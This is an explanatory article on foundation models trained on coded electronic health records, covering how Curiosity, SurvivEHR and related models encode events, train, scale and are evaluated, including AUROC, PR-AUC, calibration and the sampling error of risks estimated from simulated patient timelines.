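# Foundation models in medicine: next-event prediction on patient records, and how to judge whether it is safe to use

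## What medical foundation models are

A medical foundation model is a computer model that developers train once on a large body of clinical data, and that hospitals and researchers can then use for many purposes. The data may be doctors' notes, scans, heart traces, or the dated codes hospitals use to record diagnoses, drugs and tests. The idea comes from language technology, where a single model trained to continue text proved useful for translating, summarizing and answering questions.

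When a patient is about to leave hospital, her risk of returning within 30 days affects how soon the ward should arrange follow-up. Curiosity, a family of models from the American record-software company Epic Systems, can estimate this risk. A Curiosity model takes in her coded history up to discharge and generates simulated timelines of what might happen next, event by event. If a new hospital stay begins within 30 days in 12 out of 60 timelines, the estimated risk is 20%. If the timelines run far enough ahead, a doctor can also estimate how likely she is to need an emergency department in the coming year by counting the timelines that include an emergency visit, without retraining the model.

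*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) tested the readmission estimate from three general models, called Comet, on 10,000 randomly chosen discharges. It excluded patients who returned within a day, because many of those cases are transfers or clerical errors. The largest Comet model scored 0.770 on AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best model trained only to predict readmission scored about 0.72, and the smallest Comet model scored 0.706, so a general model is not always better than a specialized one.

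### Task-specific models and foundation models

The risk models that hospitals already use are task-specific, meaning that each predicts one outcome. To build one, a team defines the outcome, collects records of past patients whose outcome is known (labelled examples), chooses the inputs and fits the model. The oldest are simple scores with fixed weights, such as the UKPDS risk engine for people with diabetes. In the narrative review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, the computer scientists Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) credit such scores with one advantage over later models, which is that anyone can check them in full.

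Models trained to predict a single outcome are limited by the supply of labels. In *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique For Electronic Health Record Data*, Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020) started with 3.4 million patient records from Stanford's hospitals. These yielded 187,866 discharges for a readmission model, of which 29,693 were followed by a readmission, and 4,294 deaths for a model of death in hospital. Large neural networks need more examples than that. Steinberg and colleagues noted that networks trained for one outcome at a time had often done no better than standard statistical models given simple counts of codes.

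Pretraining is a way around the shortage. In this first, general stage, the model learns from every record, including those of patients who never had the outcome of interest, without task-specific labels. There are then several ways to get a prediction from the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. A linear probe leaves the pretrained model unchanged and fits a simple classifier to the list of numbers that represents the patient inside the model. Zero-shot prediction uses no task-specific training, and Curiosity's readmission estimate is an example.

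Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan set three conditions for calling something a foundation model. Its developers must have pretrained it on broad data, usually a million units or more, without a single clinical label as the target. Users must then adapt it to several tasks, by fine-tuning, a probe, or examples and retrieved documents in its input. And someone must have shown that it transfers to at least one task, site or population absent from pretraining. The third condition is useful because it requires evidence, not just size. The second is too narrow if taken literally, since Curiosity's simulations involve none of the listed forms of adaptation. A plainer definition, a model trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks, avoids this problem.

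### What a patient record contains

The patient record, or electronic health record (EHR), contains free text such as clinic letters and ward notes. It also contains structured entries, which are dated codes for diagnoses, tests, drugs, procedures and visits.

Patient records list diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In the American clinical version, ICD-10-CM, codes E08 to E13 cover diabetes, E10 is type 1 diabetes, and E10.1 is type 1 diabetes with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification arranges drugs in a similar hierarchy. Metformin is A10BA02, and all codes that start with A10 are for diabetes drugs. LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) identifies tests but not their results, so the code 4548-4 shows that a laboratory measured HbA1c, a marker of average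 blood sugar over recent months, and the record gives the value alongside the code.

A code shows what somebody entered, often for billing, which can differ from what happened to the patient. Waxler and colleagues cite an earlier study of Epic's database in which lupus appeared less common than expected when counted by diagnosis codes. Patients also go to other hospitals whose entries never reach the record. A gap in the record may therefore mean that the patient was healthy or was treated elsewhere.

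### Next-token prediction

Developers convert the patient's record into a sequence of tokens for the model. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary and may stand for a diagnosis, part of a drug code, a test, a band of results or a length of time. A very short record might be: female; aged 60 to 64; office visit; type 2 diabetes; metformin; three to six months pass; HbA1c test; result in the eighth of ten bands.

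Next-token prediction works through such a sequence from left to right. At each position the model assigns a probability to every item in the vocabulary, given everything so far. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token: about 0.7 if it gave 50%, about 3.0 if it gave 5%. Over many millions of records, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average penalty smaller. Multiplied together, the step-by-step probabilities give the probability of the whole record:

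P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Such a model can use the same formula to simulate how a record might continue, by drawing a next token according to the probabilities, adding it to the record, and repeating.

Most recent models do this with a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, computes how much weight to give each earlier token in the current prediction, so a diagnosis from ten years ago can affect the prediction as directly as yesterday's blood test. GPT-type transformers predict the next token using only earlier ones, while BERT-type transformers fill in missing tokens using those on both sides.

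Patient records are only partly like language, though. *Med-BERT* (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) lists the differences. Words come in a clear order and are evenly spaced, whereas codes from a single visit may have no order and visits can be years apart. Neighbouring visits may also be largely unrelated, and records are usually incomplete and sometimes wrong.

### Events, language, images and signals

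Medical foundation models differ most in the data they learn from. Event models train on sequences of coded medical events. Most of the recent ones, including Curiosity, learn by predicting the next token. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) describes RAVEN, which instead learned to predict the full set of events at a patient's next visit, using records from about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health. Its developers gave less weight in training to conditions the patient already had, because a model can otherwise do well by repeating old diagnoses and learn little about new ones.

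Language models train on prose, and the large ones behind today's chatbots also learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They can process a discharge letter, which an event model like Curiosity cannot, and they answer in sentences. A coded record can also be written out as text for a language model, which blurs the distinction. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) compares the two approaches. In one set-up, a language model receives the patient's history in words, with an instruction to reply 1 for a future case and 0 otherwise. In another, each medical code is a single token, and the model does not receive the wording of the diagnosis.

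Models of medical images and signals mostly learn by methods other than next-token prediction. RETFound trained on 1.6 million images of the retina by reconstructing parts that its developers had hidden. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) describes SleepFM, which was trained on more than 585,000 hours of overnight recordings from about 65,000 people. Each recording combines brain activity, heart rhythm, muscle activity and breathing. The training method, contrastive learning, rewards the model for giving similar representations to signals from the same stretch of the same recording, and dissimilar representations to signals from different stretches or recordings. The paper calls its five-second windows of signal "tokens", but the model is not trained to predict the next token.

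SleepFM cannot generate a patient's future, so every use needs an extra component trained on labelled outcomes. For disease prediction, Thapa and colleagues took those labels from diagnosis codes in patients' records. The resulting system ranked people well by their future risk of 130 conditions, including dementia and heart failure. However, doctors had referred most of the participants for sleep studies, so they were not a sample of the public.

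### How event models developed

The first transformers for coded records copied BERT. In *BEHRT*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2020) treated each diagnosis as a word, each visit as a sentence and the whole history as a document. They trained the model to recover hidden diagnoses in the records of 1.6 million British patients, then fine-tuned it to predict 301 conditions. Med-BERT followed in 2021. It was pretrained on the records of 28 million American patients and was also trained to predict whether a patient had ever stayed in hospital for more than seven days. Meanwhile, Steinberg and colleagues had developed CLMBR, which predicted later codes from earlier ones instead of recovering hidden ones. It used an older kind of network that processes a sequence step by step, and they used it to produce representations for other models.

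Models that simulate patients' futures became prominent in 2024. Foresight converted clinical notes into standard medical concepts, combined them with coded data and fed the result to a GPT-type model. ETHOS, by Renc and colleagues, generated patients' futures from coded events alone and used them to estimate risks without task-specific training. In September 2025, *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, by Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, presented Delphi-2M, which predicts both the next diagnosis and the time until it occurs. Curiosity, also from 2025, uses an encoding largely similar to that of ETHOS and applies it to the records of 118 million patients.

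### AUROC, PR-AUC and calibration

Three measures recur in nearly every test of these models. Suppose a model scores five discharged patients, and the first and third on its list later return to hospital:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Readmitted? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | yes |
| B | 40% | no |
| C | 30% | yes |
| D | 20% | no |
| E | 10% | no |

AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the outcome ranks above a random patient without it. There are six such pairs here. Patient A ranks above B, D and E; patient C ranks above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

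PR-AUC summarises precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Going down the list, precision is 1 out of 1 at the first true case and 2 out of 3 at the second. A common way to compute PR-AUC is to average the two, which gives 0.83 again. If the outcome becomes rarer, so that ten patients with the same score replace each of B, D and E, the AUROC stays at 0.83. But the PR-AUC drops to 0.58, because patient C is now twelfth on the list, where precision is 2 out of 12. The ranking is no worse, but a nurse working down the list now meets ten false alarms before the second true case.

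For rare diseases, AUROC and PR-AUC can favour different models. When Waxler and colleagues predicted a first diagnosis of dementia within two years, the task-specific model had a higher AUROC than the largest Curiosity model (0.933 against 0.921) but a lower PR-AUC (0.106 against 0.152). Both PR-AUCs are much lower than the AUROCs, mainly because fewer than 1.5% of the patients were later diagnosed.

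A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Of 100 patients given a risk of 30%, about 30 should have the outcome. If only 15 do, the model overstates the risk twofold, and a clinic that offers extra care above some threshold will offer it to the wrong number of people. AUROC and PR-AUC don't reflect this error because they depend only on the order of the risks, so halving every risk in the table above would leave both unchanged. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. About 16% of discharges in the Stanford data led to readmission, so a model that gave every patient a 16% risk would be well calibrated on average but have an AUROC of 0.5.

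These calculations require knowing what happened to each patient, but records often end before the outcome is known because patients move away or change hospitals. Statisticians call this censoring. An evaluation that counts these patients as healthy will get the risks wrong.

### Why generality raises safety questions

A fault in a foundation model can affect every use of the model, whereas a fault in a task-specific readmission model affects only readmission estimates. If simulated timelines contain too many hospital stays, the model will overstate readmissions, next year's admissions and any complication that is counted only when it happens in hospital. Missing lupus codes would distort the answer to every question that involves lupus. Separate models trained on the same faulty records would share some of these errors. Updating a single shared model can correct a fault in every use at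 once, but a bad update can also introduce one in every use.

Testing is the harder problem. Waxler and colleagues examined 78 tasks, a lot for the field, but Curiosity's vocabulary has 7,105 tokens, and a user can ask about many of them, alone or combined, over any period and for any group of patients. Good performance on one question is only weak evidence of good performance on another. The largest model beat the task-specific model at predicting readmission, but for patients starting or changing treatment for high cholesterol, it did worse than task-specific models on all eight outcomes tested, including heart attack and stroke. The researchers could not explain why. They also reported results for the test population as a whole and did not check particular groups of patients within it.

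Some uses of a model need a different kind of test. A hospital that supplied no training data needs external validation, which tests the model on patients from such institutions. The hospital's patients and coding habits may differ from those in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. Using the model to choose between two drugs raises a different problem, called confounding. If sicker people tend to get the stronger drug, that drug can look harmful in the records. A model can therefore predict accurately who will fall ill, with excellent calibration, and still be wrong about which drug would be better for a patient.

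## Turning patient records into tokens and training on them

An event model can use only the information its developers encode as tokens. If blood pressure has no token, a dangerously high reading cannot change any prediction. The encoding and the training objective therefore limit a model before anyone tries it on a patient. Curiosity is a useful example because its developers published both in detail. Waxler and colleagues first named it the Cosmos Medical Event Transformer (CoMET or Comet), and Epic now calls it Curiosity.

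### The patients in Curiosity's data

Curiosity's records come from Cosmos, a database that pools de-identified records from health systems that use Epic's software. In August 2025, Cosmos covered more than 300 million patients and 310 health systems in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia.

Waxler and colleagues kept only the patients who were aged 18 to 120 on 1 January 2012 and had at least two successive face-to-face encounters within a two-year period between that date and 17 April 2025. An encounter is any contact with care, such as an office visit, a hospital stay or a video call. The encounter rule removes people who get most of their care outside Cosmos and whose records would have large gaps. But it also removes healthy people who rarely see a doctor, so the remaining patients probably use more care than the general public.

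This left 118 million patients with 8.5 billion encounters and 115 billion medical events, or 151 billion tokens. The researchers set aside a random tenth of the patients for testing and trained on the other 106 million, whose records made up 136 billion tokens. Epic (2026) has since described Curiosity as trained on more than 300 million patients, although Epic's *Comet, a New Medical Intelligence for Clinical and Operational Insights* mentions only a subset of Cosmos. Newer versions may have used more records, or the larger figure may be the size of the whole database. The published results come from the smaller set.

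Waxler and colleagues left out children because their care follows different patterns, such as routine check-ups, growth charts and age-dependent doses. The age rule also excludes adults who turned 18 after 1 January 2012, so the youngest patient in the data was 31 by April 2025, and every record of a 20-year-old dates from 2014 or earlier. A hospital that used the model for a 20-year-old today would be relying on patterns of care from more than a decade ago.

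The data leave out clinical notes, images, free-text results, vital signs and allergies. They include doctors' drug orders but not records of which drugs nurses gave. These gaps probably matter most for patients in hospital, because changes in blood pressure or breathing are often the first sign that someone is getting worse.

### A vocabulary of 7,105 tokens

Waxler and colleagues fixed the vocabulary in advance from medical coding systems. Developers of language models usually build the vocabulary from the most frequent strings of letters in the training text.

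| Kind of entry | Tokens in the vocabulary | How the model's input represents one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 2,429 | one to three tokens |
| Billed procedures | 1,500 | one token |
| Reasons for a visit | 1,298 | a complaint, sometimes followed by a part of the body |
| Laboratory tests | 1,000 | one token for the test, followed by a result token |
| Test results | 10 | one token for the tenth (decile) in which the result falls |
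| Department specialties | 299 | one token |
| Drug orders | 289 | three tokens |
| Starts and ends of encounters | 226 | one token each |
| Sex, race, age and starting year | 37 | one token each |
| Elapsed time | 13 | one or more tokens |
| Markers such as "beginning of sequence" | 4 | one token |

Splitting the codes keeps the vocabulary small. An ICD-10-CM diagnosis code has up to seven characters, and the encoding splits it after the third and the fifth. For example, S52.501A, a first visit for a closed fracture at the lower end of the right radius, becomes S52, 50 and 1A. The first token identifies a fracture of the forearm, and the other two add detail. The model can represent tens of thousands of codes with 2,429 of these tokens, but it can also combine them into codes that do not exist. This happened in about 0.01% of the diagnoses that the largest model generated.

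The encoding cuts ATC drug codes in the same places, so metformin (A10BA02) becomes A10, BA and 02. The shared A10 token lets the model apply some of what it has learned about common diabetes drugs to a rare one.

The researchers divided the recorded results for each combination of test and unit into ten equally large groups. All 1,000 tests share the same ten decile tokens, so "decile 8" represents a different range of values after a potassium test than after a cholesterol test.

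The time tokens represent gaps between entries, in ranges from "1–5 minutes" to "3–6 months". For longer gaps, the encoding repeats a six-month token, so two and a half years without an entry becomes five tokens.

Events mostly appear in the order they happened. Diagnoses are the exception because Cosmos records their date but not their time. The encoding places them at the start of the encounter, in random order, even if the doctor made them at the end. A diagnosis can then come before the blood test that led to it, so a careless test of the model can include the answer in the input.

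### A short record encoded by hand

Suppose a 62-year-old woman visits a new family doctor in March 2019 because she is tired. The doctor measures her blood pressure at 165/95, records type 2 diabetes and prescribes 500 mg of metformin twice a day. Four months later she comes back, and an HbA1c test gives 8.1%. The doctor notes that her husband has died and that she often forgets her tablets.

| In the record | Tokens |
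|---|---|
| White woman, aged 62 at her first visit in 2019 | female; White; age 60–64; 45–49 years since 1970; beginning of sequence |
| 9:00, office visit in family medicine for fatigue | office visit starts; family medicine; fatigue |
| Blood pressure 165/95 | (none) |
| Type 2 diabetes without complications, E11.9 | E11; 9 |
| 9:04, metformin 500 mg twice a day | 1–5 minutes; A10; BA; 02 |
| 9:07, end of visit | 1–5 minutes; office visit ends |
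| Four months later, office visit in family medicine | 3–6 months; office visit starts; family medicine |
| Type 2 diabetes again | E11; 9 |
| Three minutes later, HbA1c of 8.1% | 1–5 minutes; HbA1c; decile 9 |
| Note on her husband and her tablets | (none) |
| Two minutes later, end of visit | 1–5 minutes; office visit ends |

Her history is now 26 tokens long. The tokens leave out her high blood pressure, a recent bereavement and a likely reason for the poor HbA1c result, all of which a doctor would see. The metformin tokens give the drug but not its dose, and they can't show whether she took it.

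### What the encoding loses

Deciles work badly at the extremes. Suppose the top tenth of potassium results starts at 4.8 millimoles per litre. The model then receives the same token for a result of 5.0, which is normal or nearly so, and a result of 7.0, which is an emergency that can stop the heart. In the middle of the range, where results are close together, two almost identical values can fall on either side of a boundary and get different tokens. Waxler and colleagues chose groups of equal size because these balance how often each token appears and accommodate the different units that laboratories use, but they acknowledged that this loses detail at the extremes.

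The coarse result tokens also limit what the model can predict. When Waxler and colleagues forecast HbA1c about three months ahead for patients with diabetes, the largest model was wrong by 1.21 percentage points on average, compared with 1.05 for the best task-specific model. It also did worse on all three cholesterol measures. The researchers blamed the decile tokens. To turn a simulated decile into a number, they drew a value at random from its range, which adds noise. Coarse inputs are a less likely explanation, because the task-specific models were trained on the same tokens.

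The categories in the table account for all 7,105 tokens, and none of them marks a death either. When a patient dies, the record stops, much as it would if she had moved to another city. Researchers therefore cannot count deaths in simulated timelines without changing the vocabulary, and training gives the model no direct way to distinguish a patient who died from one whose record ended for another reason.

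Curiosity can process at most 8,192 tokens at once. The average patient has 1,278, but many have far more, and these likely include some of the sickest. When a record exceeds the limit, the encoding drops the oldest part, including the opening tokens for sex, race and age.

### The training objective and what it rewards

Training adjusts Curiosity's internal numbers, its parameters, to minimise the next-token loss, which is the sum of the penalties for all the tokens in the training records:

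L(θ) = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and xᵢ for the token at position i. If the model predicts the three tokens of the metformin order in the invented record, A10, BA and 02, with probabilities of 20%, 70% and 98% in turn, the penalties are 1.61, 0.36 and 0.02. The first penalty makes up most of the total because it is hard to predict that the doctor will order a diabetes drug at that moment. The last is small because 02 is almost certain after the first two tokens.

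Each token counts equally in this sum, whatever its medical importance, so common entries dominate training. Every encounter needs at least a start token, a department token and an end token, which add up to about 25 billion tokens over 8.5 billion encounters, or 17% of the total. Test results, at two tokens each, account for another 35 billion. Inpatient stays make up only 0.76% of encounters.

Training therefore rewards the model for predicting what people will record. That depends on illness, but also on when doctors order tests, which codes a hospital can bill for and how often a patient can get an appointment. For example, Curiosity's procedure tokens are billing codes, some of which describe the level of service charged for a visit.

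Another model's forecasts reflect both patients' health and the care they receive. Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *SurvivEHR*, trained an event model on records from English general practices and examined what it forecast after various diagnoses. It often forecast metformin after type 2 diabetes, as expected. But it also forecast anti-inflammatory painkillers after osteoporosis, which they do not treat, and antidepressants after visual impairment. This is probably because some people with osteoporosis are in pain and some people who lose their sight become depressed. When the researchers gave an invented patient a higher weight, higher blood pressure and a smoking habit, her predicted risks of diabetes and heart failure rose. So did the predicted chance that someone would measure her body mass index again, which reflects her doctor's habits more than her health.

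Whether it is a fault that the model predicts the record rather than the patient's health depends on how the model is used. A hospital planning its beds needs to know how many people will be admitted, for whatever reason, so it needs a forecast of the record. A doctor looking for undiagnosed kidney disease needs to know whether the patient has the disease, even if it is never recorded. If a patient rarely gets blood tests because she can't afford them, the most accurate forecast of her record is that it will contain no kidney disease, even if her kidneys are failing, and more training would make the model more confident in that forecast.

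### Other training objectives

BEHRT and Med-BERT are trained to fill in hidden codes, which can be too easy because the model also uses later entries. If the hidden code is type 2 diabetes and metformin appears a week later, the answer is obvious, but a doctor making a forecast doesn't have next week's prescriptions. The method can still produce useful representations for a classifier. TransformEHR, a model from 2023, comes closer to forecasting because its developers trained it to predict all the codes in a future visit from earlier visits.

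Curiosity receives diagnoses from the same day in random order, which no model can predict. If a doctor records three diagnoses on one day, there are six possible orders, so the order alone adds an average of log 6, or about 1.8, to even a perfect model's loss. Next-visit prediction, which RAVEN uses, avoids this penalty by predicting the whole set of codes at once. However, a set doesn't show what happened first within a long hospital stay.

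Time-to-event training teaches a model both whether and when an event will occur. Next-token models like Curiosity handle time indirectly. To simulate ten years with no recorded events, Curiosity has to generate the six-month token twenty times in a row, and small errors in the probability at each step add up. Gadd and colleagues point out that gaps of many years are common in general practice, where records can span a lifetime. MOTOR, an earlier time-to-event model, estimates a rate for each outcome, which can change from one time interval to the next. Delphi-2M models waiting times with exponential distributions.

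These models must also deal with competing risks, which are events that prevent one another. Suppose that 100 people in their eighties are followed for five years, and that 20 have a stroke while 40 die of something else first. The chance of a stroke within five years was 20%. An analysis that treats the deaths as censoring, as if those 40 people had moved away, assumes they would have gone on to have strokes at the same rate as everyone else. If the rates of stroke and death are constant, this analysis estimates the risk at about 26%. According to Gadd and colleagues, MOTOR treats competing events as censoring, and SurvivEHR was designed to avoid this.

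A newer approach drops the vocabulary. Yang, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Clin-JEPA*, turned each hour of an intensive-care record into text and used a language model to convert it into a list of 4,096 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next hour's list from the earlier ones, the treatments given and the patient's basic details. New kinds of measurement need no new tokens, and the model receives a potassium of 7.0 as "7.0". The language model can make prediction trivially easy by producing the same list for every patient, which Yang and colleagues prevented with a five-phase training schedule. However, a doctor can't read the predicted lists as events, and so can't check whether a simulated future makes sense.

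### SurvivEHR: predicting the next event and its timing

SurvivEHR is the most detailed test so far of competing-risk training on patient records. Gadd and colleagues used data on 26.5 million patients from 1,478 practices in England, taken from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of British general-practice records. They split the patients by practice, so that no practice supplied both training and test patients. The training set had 23.6 million patients.

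SurvivEHR's 263 kinds of event cover 74 long-term conditions, 81 classes of drugs, and 108 tests and measurements. Unlike Curiosity, it includes blood pressure and body mass index. It also uses the actual value of each result instead of a decile, although the researchers removed outliers first. Only 51 million of the roughly 7.6 billion events are diagnoses, so the next event in a record is nearly always a prescription or a test.

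Given a patient's history h, the model estimates a curve for each kind of event k:

Fₖ(t | h) = P(the next event is of kind k and occurs within time t | h)

All 263 curves come from one shared network. They can never fall over time, but their shape is otherwise unconstrained, so event rates need not be constant. If fₖ is the slope of the curve for events of kind k, the training loss for observing such an event after a gap Δt is −log fₖ(Δt | h). This loss is low only if the model gives high probability to the right event at about the right time. A smaller term in the loss trains the model to predict numerical results.

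The published pretraining formula covers only observed events. It has no term for the time between a patient's last entry and the end of follow-up, so the method properly accounts for censored patients only during fine-tuning, when the outcome is a specific disease within a fixed period.

Gadd and colleagues first tested how highly the model ranked the event that actually came next. On average, it was within the top 1.6 of the 263 possibilities. Ranking events by how common they are put it in the top 36. A network with the same basic design, but trained to classify the next event without predicting its timing, put it only in the top 80. The researchers concluded that ignoring time can do harm. But a classifier that had learned only how common each event is would have matched the ranking by frequency, so doing much worse suggests a problem with how the classifier was trained or scored. This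 makes the comparison hard to interpret, and it is weak evidence against models like Curiosity, which at least have time tokens.

SurvivEHR was much less successful at forecasting several events in a row. After four steps, it no longer beat the ranking by frequency.

The researchers then tested predictions over five years. For patients newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, the outcomes were high blood pressure (hypertension) and cardiovascular disease. For 50-year-olds who already had several long-term conditions, the outcome was any new one. The scores below are time-dependent concordance, which is similar to AUROC but accounts for when events happen. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

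| Outcome within five years | Pretrained only | Trained from scratch | Pretrained and fine-tuned | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.561 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.772 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.555 | 0.648 | 0.691 | 0.667 |
| New long-term condition | not reported | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.601 |

Without fine-tuning, the model was little better than guessing. This is unsurprising because hypertension is rarely the next entry in a record, even when it is likely within five years. After fine-tuning, SurvivEHR had the best score for every outcome, and its predicted risks matched the observed risks well.

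Pretraining explains only part of that advantage. For hypertension, the same network trained from scratch on 572,096 patients scored 0.816, so pretraining added 0.008. It helped more with the other two outcomes, and the benefit was largest when there were fewer than 100,000 patients to train on. The comparison models also had much less information. According to Gadd and colleagues, each received basic details about the patient and a yes or no for whether each kind of event had ever occurred. These inputs showed whether a patient's blood pressure had been measured, but not the reading. That is a serious handicap for predicting hypertension, and it may make SurvivEHR's lead over ordinary statistical models look larger than it is.

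Pretraining also helped in a single region. A network trained from scratch on only patients in North East England scored 0.524 for hypertension, while the version pretrained on national data and then fine-tuned on those patients scored 0.825. For cardiovascular disease, though, a Cox model, a standard statistical method for predicting when events occur, scored 0.666, higher than the fine-tuned network's 0.637. SurvivEHR did better than BEHRT on all three outcomes in this region. But BEHRT was trained only on the North East, while SurvivEHR was first pretrained on national data, so the comparison can't show that competing-risk training is better than training a model to fill in hidden codes.

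Nobody has yet trained a model like Curiosity and a model like SurvivEHR on the same patients and compared their predictions over the same period. Gadd and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Until then, the main argument for time-to-event training is how it handles censoring and death, a known weakness of next-token prediction.

### How large a model to train

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on fewer tokens or a small model on more. Scaling studies look for the best balance. Waxler and colleagues trained models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters at four fixed levels of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. At each level the loss formed a U-shaped curve. Models that were too small could not capture the patterns in the data, and models that were too large ran out of budget before they had learned enough. The researchers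 took the lowest point of each curve and fitted two power laws, where C is compute, N is the best number of parameters and D is the best number of training tokens:

N ∝ C^0.520  and  D ∝ C^0.512

With ten times the compute, the best model has about 3.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.3 times as many tokens. These scaling exponents are close to those found for language models. They come from only four levels of compute, so small differences between them mean little.

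Waxler and colleagues used these fits to choose the sizes of the three published models. The small one has 62 million parameters and trained on 90 billion tokens, the medium one has 119 million and trained on 160 billion, and the large one has 1 billion and trained on 1.7 trillion. The researchers put the best ratio at about 1,000 tokens per parameter, although the three models range from about 1,340 to 1,700. A common rule of thumb for language models is around 20, and nobody has shown why medical events need so many more.

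At this ratio, a hospital with a billion tokens of records could properly train a model of only about a million parameters, unless it reused the same records many times. Even with Epic's data, the large model's 1.7 trillion training tokens required more than twelve passes over the records. By the fitted formulas, a model with ten times the compute would need about 5.5 trillion tokens, or about forty passes unless Epic added more patients. A model learns less from a repeated record than from a new one, so the gains could be smaller than the formulas suggest.

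An earlier study, *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025), reached this limit. It shares several Microsoft researchers with the Curiosity paper and applied the same method to MIMIC-IV, a public database of a few hundred thousand patients from one Boston hospital. Predictions of death in intensive care and of readmission within 30 days improved as the models grew to 28 million parameters, but there was too little data to train larger models well.

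The exponents also vary between datasets. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.34 and the best number of tokens to the power 0.69. With ten times the compute, the best model would have about 2.2 times the parameters and train on about 4.9 times the tokens. A team with different records or a different encoding should run its own scaling experiments before an expensive training run, instead of copying Curiosity's numbers.

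### Training loss, clinical scores and benefit to patients

A model with a lower loss predicts tokens better, but it may not predict disease better. To find out whether it does, Waxler and colleagues tested the three models, and earlier versions saved during training, on three groups of tasks: predicting the contents of a single encounter, outcomes in type 2 diabetes, and readmission within 30 days. As the loss fell, the scores rose along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The position and steepness of the curve differed between tasks. The researchers fitted the curves without the large model's results so that they could check the prediction against them.

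This lets a developer estimate how much a larger model would improve on a task before paying to train it. But a curve fitted to one task doesn't apply to others. For predicting first heart attacks in the general population, for example, the AUROC was 0.802 for the small model, 0.804 for the medium one and 0.801 for the large one, so sixteen times as many parameters made no visible difference.

The curves also can't show whether patients benefit, because both the loss and the clinical scores come from past records of patients whose care the model did not affect. Some of the improvement may come from better prediction of billing and routine visits, which would help a hospital manage its clinics without making anyone healthier. Even a real improvement in predicting diabetic eye disease would help patients only if clinics used the predictions to examine the right people sooner and had a treatment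 that worked better when given early.

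## Estimating a patient's risk from simulated futures

A trained event model gives probabilities for the next token in a record. Hospitals usually want to know about events further ahead, such as a readmission that may come after hundreds of other entries. Most developers estimate the risk of these later events by counting how often they occur in simulated timelines.

### The algorithm

Waxler and colleagues use this procedure for Curiosity:

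1. Feed in the patient's tokens up to the moment of prediction, such as discharge.
2. Compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary and draw one at random according to those probabilities.
3. Add the token to the record. If it is a time token, move the clock forward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clock passes the end of the time window or the timeline reaches a length limit, usually 2,000 new tokens.
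5. Run the whole simulation n times from the same history.
6. Report the share of timelines that contain the outcome.

Each time token covers a range, so the clock has to advance by a single value chosen from that range. Waxler and colleagues use the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the shortest and longest times, so "3–6 months" adds about 4.2 months. Because this value is approximate, an event near the end of the window can be counted as inside it when it falls outside, or the reverse.

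The number of timelines varied by task, with 20 for the length of a hospital stay, 60 for first diagnoses and 80 for complications of diabetes. The same timelines can show how many visits a patient is likely to make and in what order events may happen.

### Sampling error

A limited number of random timelines gives an inexact answer. Let p be the share with the outcome that infinitely many timelines would give. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and p, is:

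√(p(1 − p)/n)

The earlier readmission estimate of 20%, from 12 of 60 timelines, has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the model's actual probability could easily be from 10% to 30%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many timelines, or 240.

Rare outcomes are harder because many patients get an estimate of exactly zero:

| True risk | 20 timelines | 60 timelines | 100 timelines | 1,000 timelines |
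|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% get zero | 5% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 37% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 37% |

If patients have a true risk of 1% and the model simulates 60 timelines for each, 55% of them will get an estimate of zero, about a third will get 1.7%, and the other 12% will get 3.3% or more. These errors average out over many patients, but not for the individual. A clinic that calls in everyone with an estimate above 3% will call in 12% of the patients whose risk is 1%, and it will miss some patients whose risk is much higher. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which an outcome affects one patient in 10,000. With 100 timelines each, a patient at ten times the average risk will fail to score higher than a patient at average risk more than 90% of the time.

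Waxler and colleagues tested the largest Curiosity model with different numbers of timelines. Scores rose with the number of timelines and began to level off at around 64. Scores for first diagnoses of rare diseases were the most sensitive to this number, and the researchers suggest that 60 timelines may have been too few for them. The results fit this suggestion, since the largest model had a higher AUROC than the task-specific models for only one of six rare diseases, but a higher PR-AUC for all six. AUROC falls when thousands of patients tie with an estimated risk of zero, whereas PR-AUC depends mostly on the patients ranked highest, whose estimates are above zero.

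### Errors that more timelines cannot fix

Simulating more timelines brings the estimate closer to the model's probability, which may be wrong. If the model's probability of readmission is 20% for a group of patients but only 10% of them are readmitted, a million timelines will still give an estimate very close to 20%.

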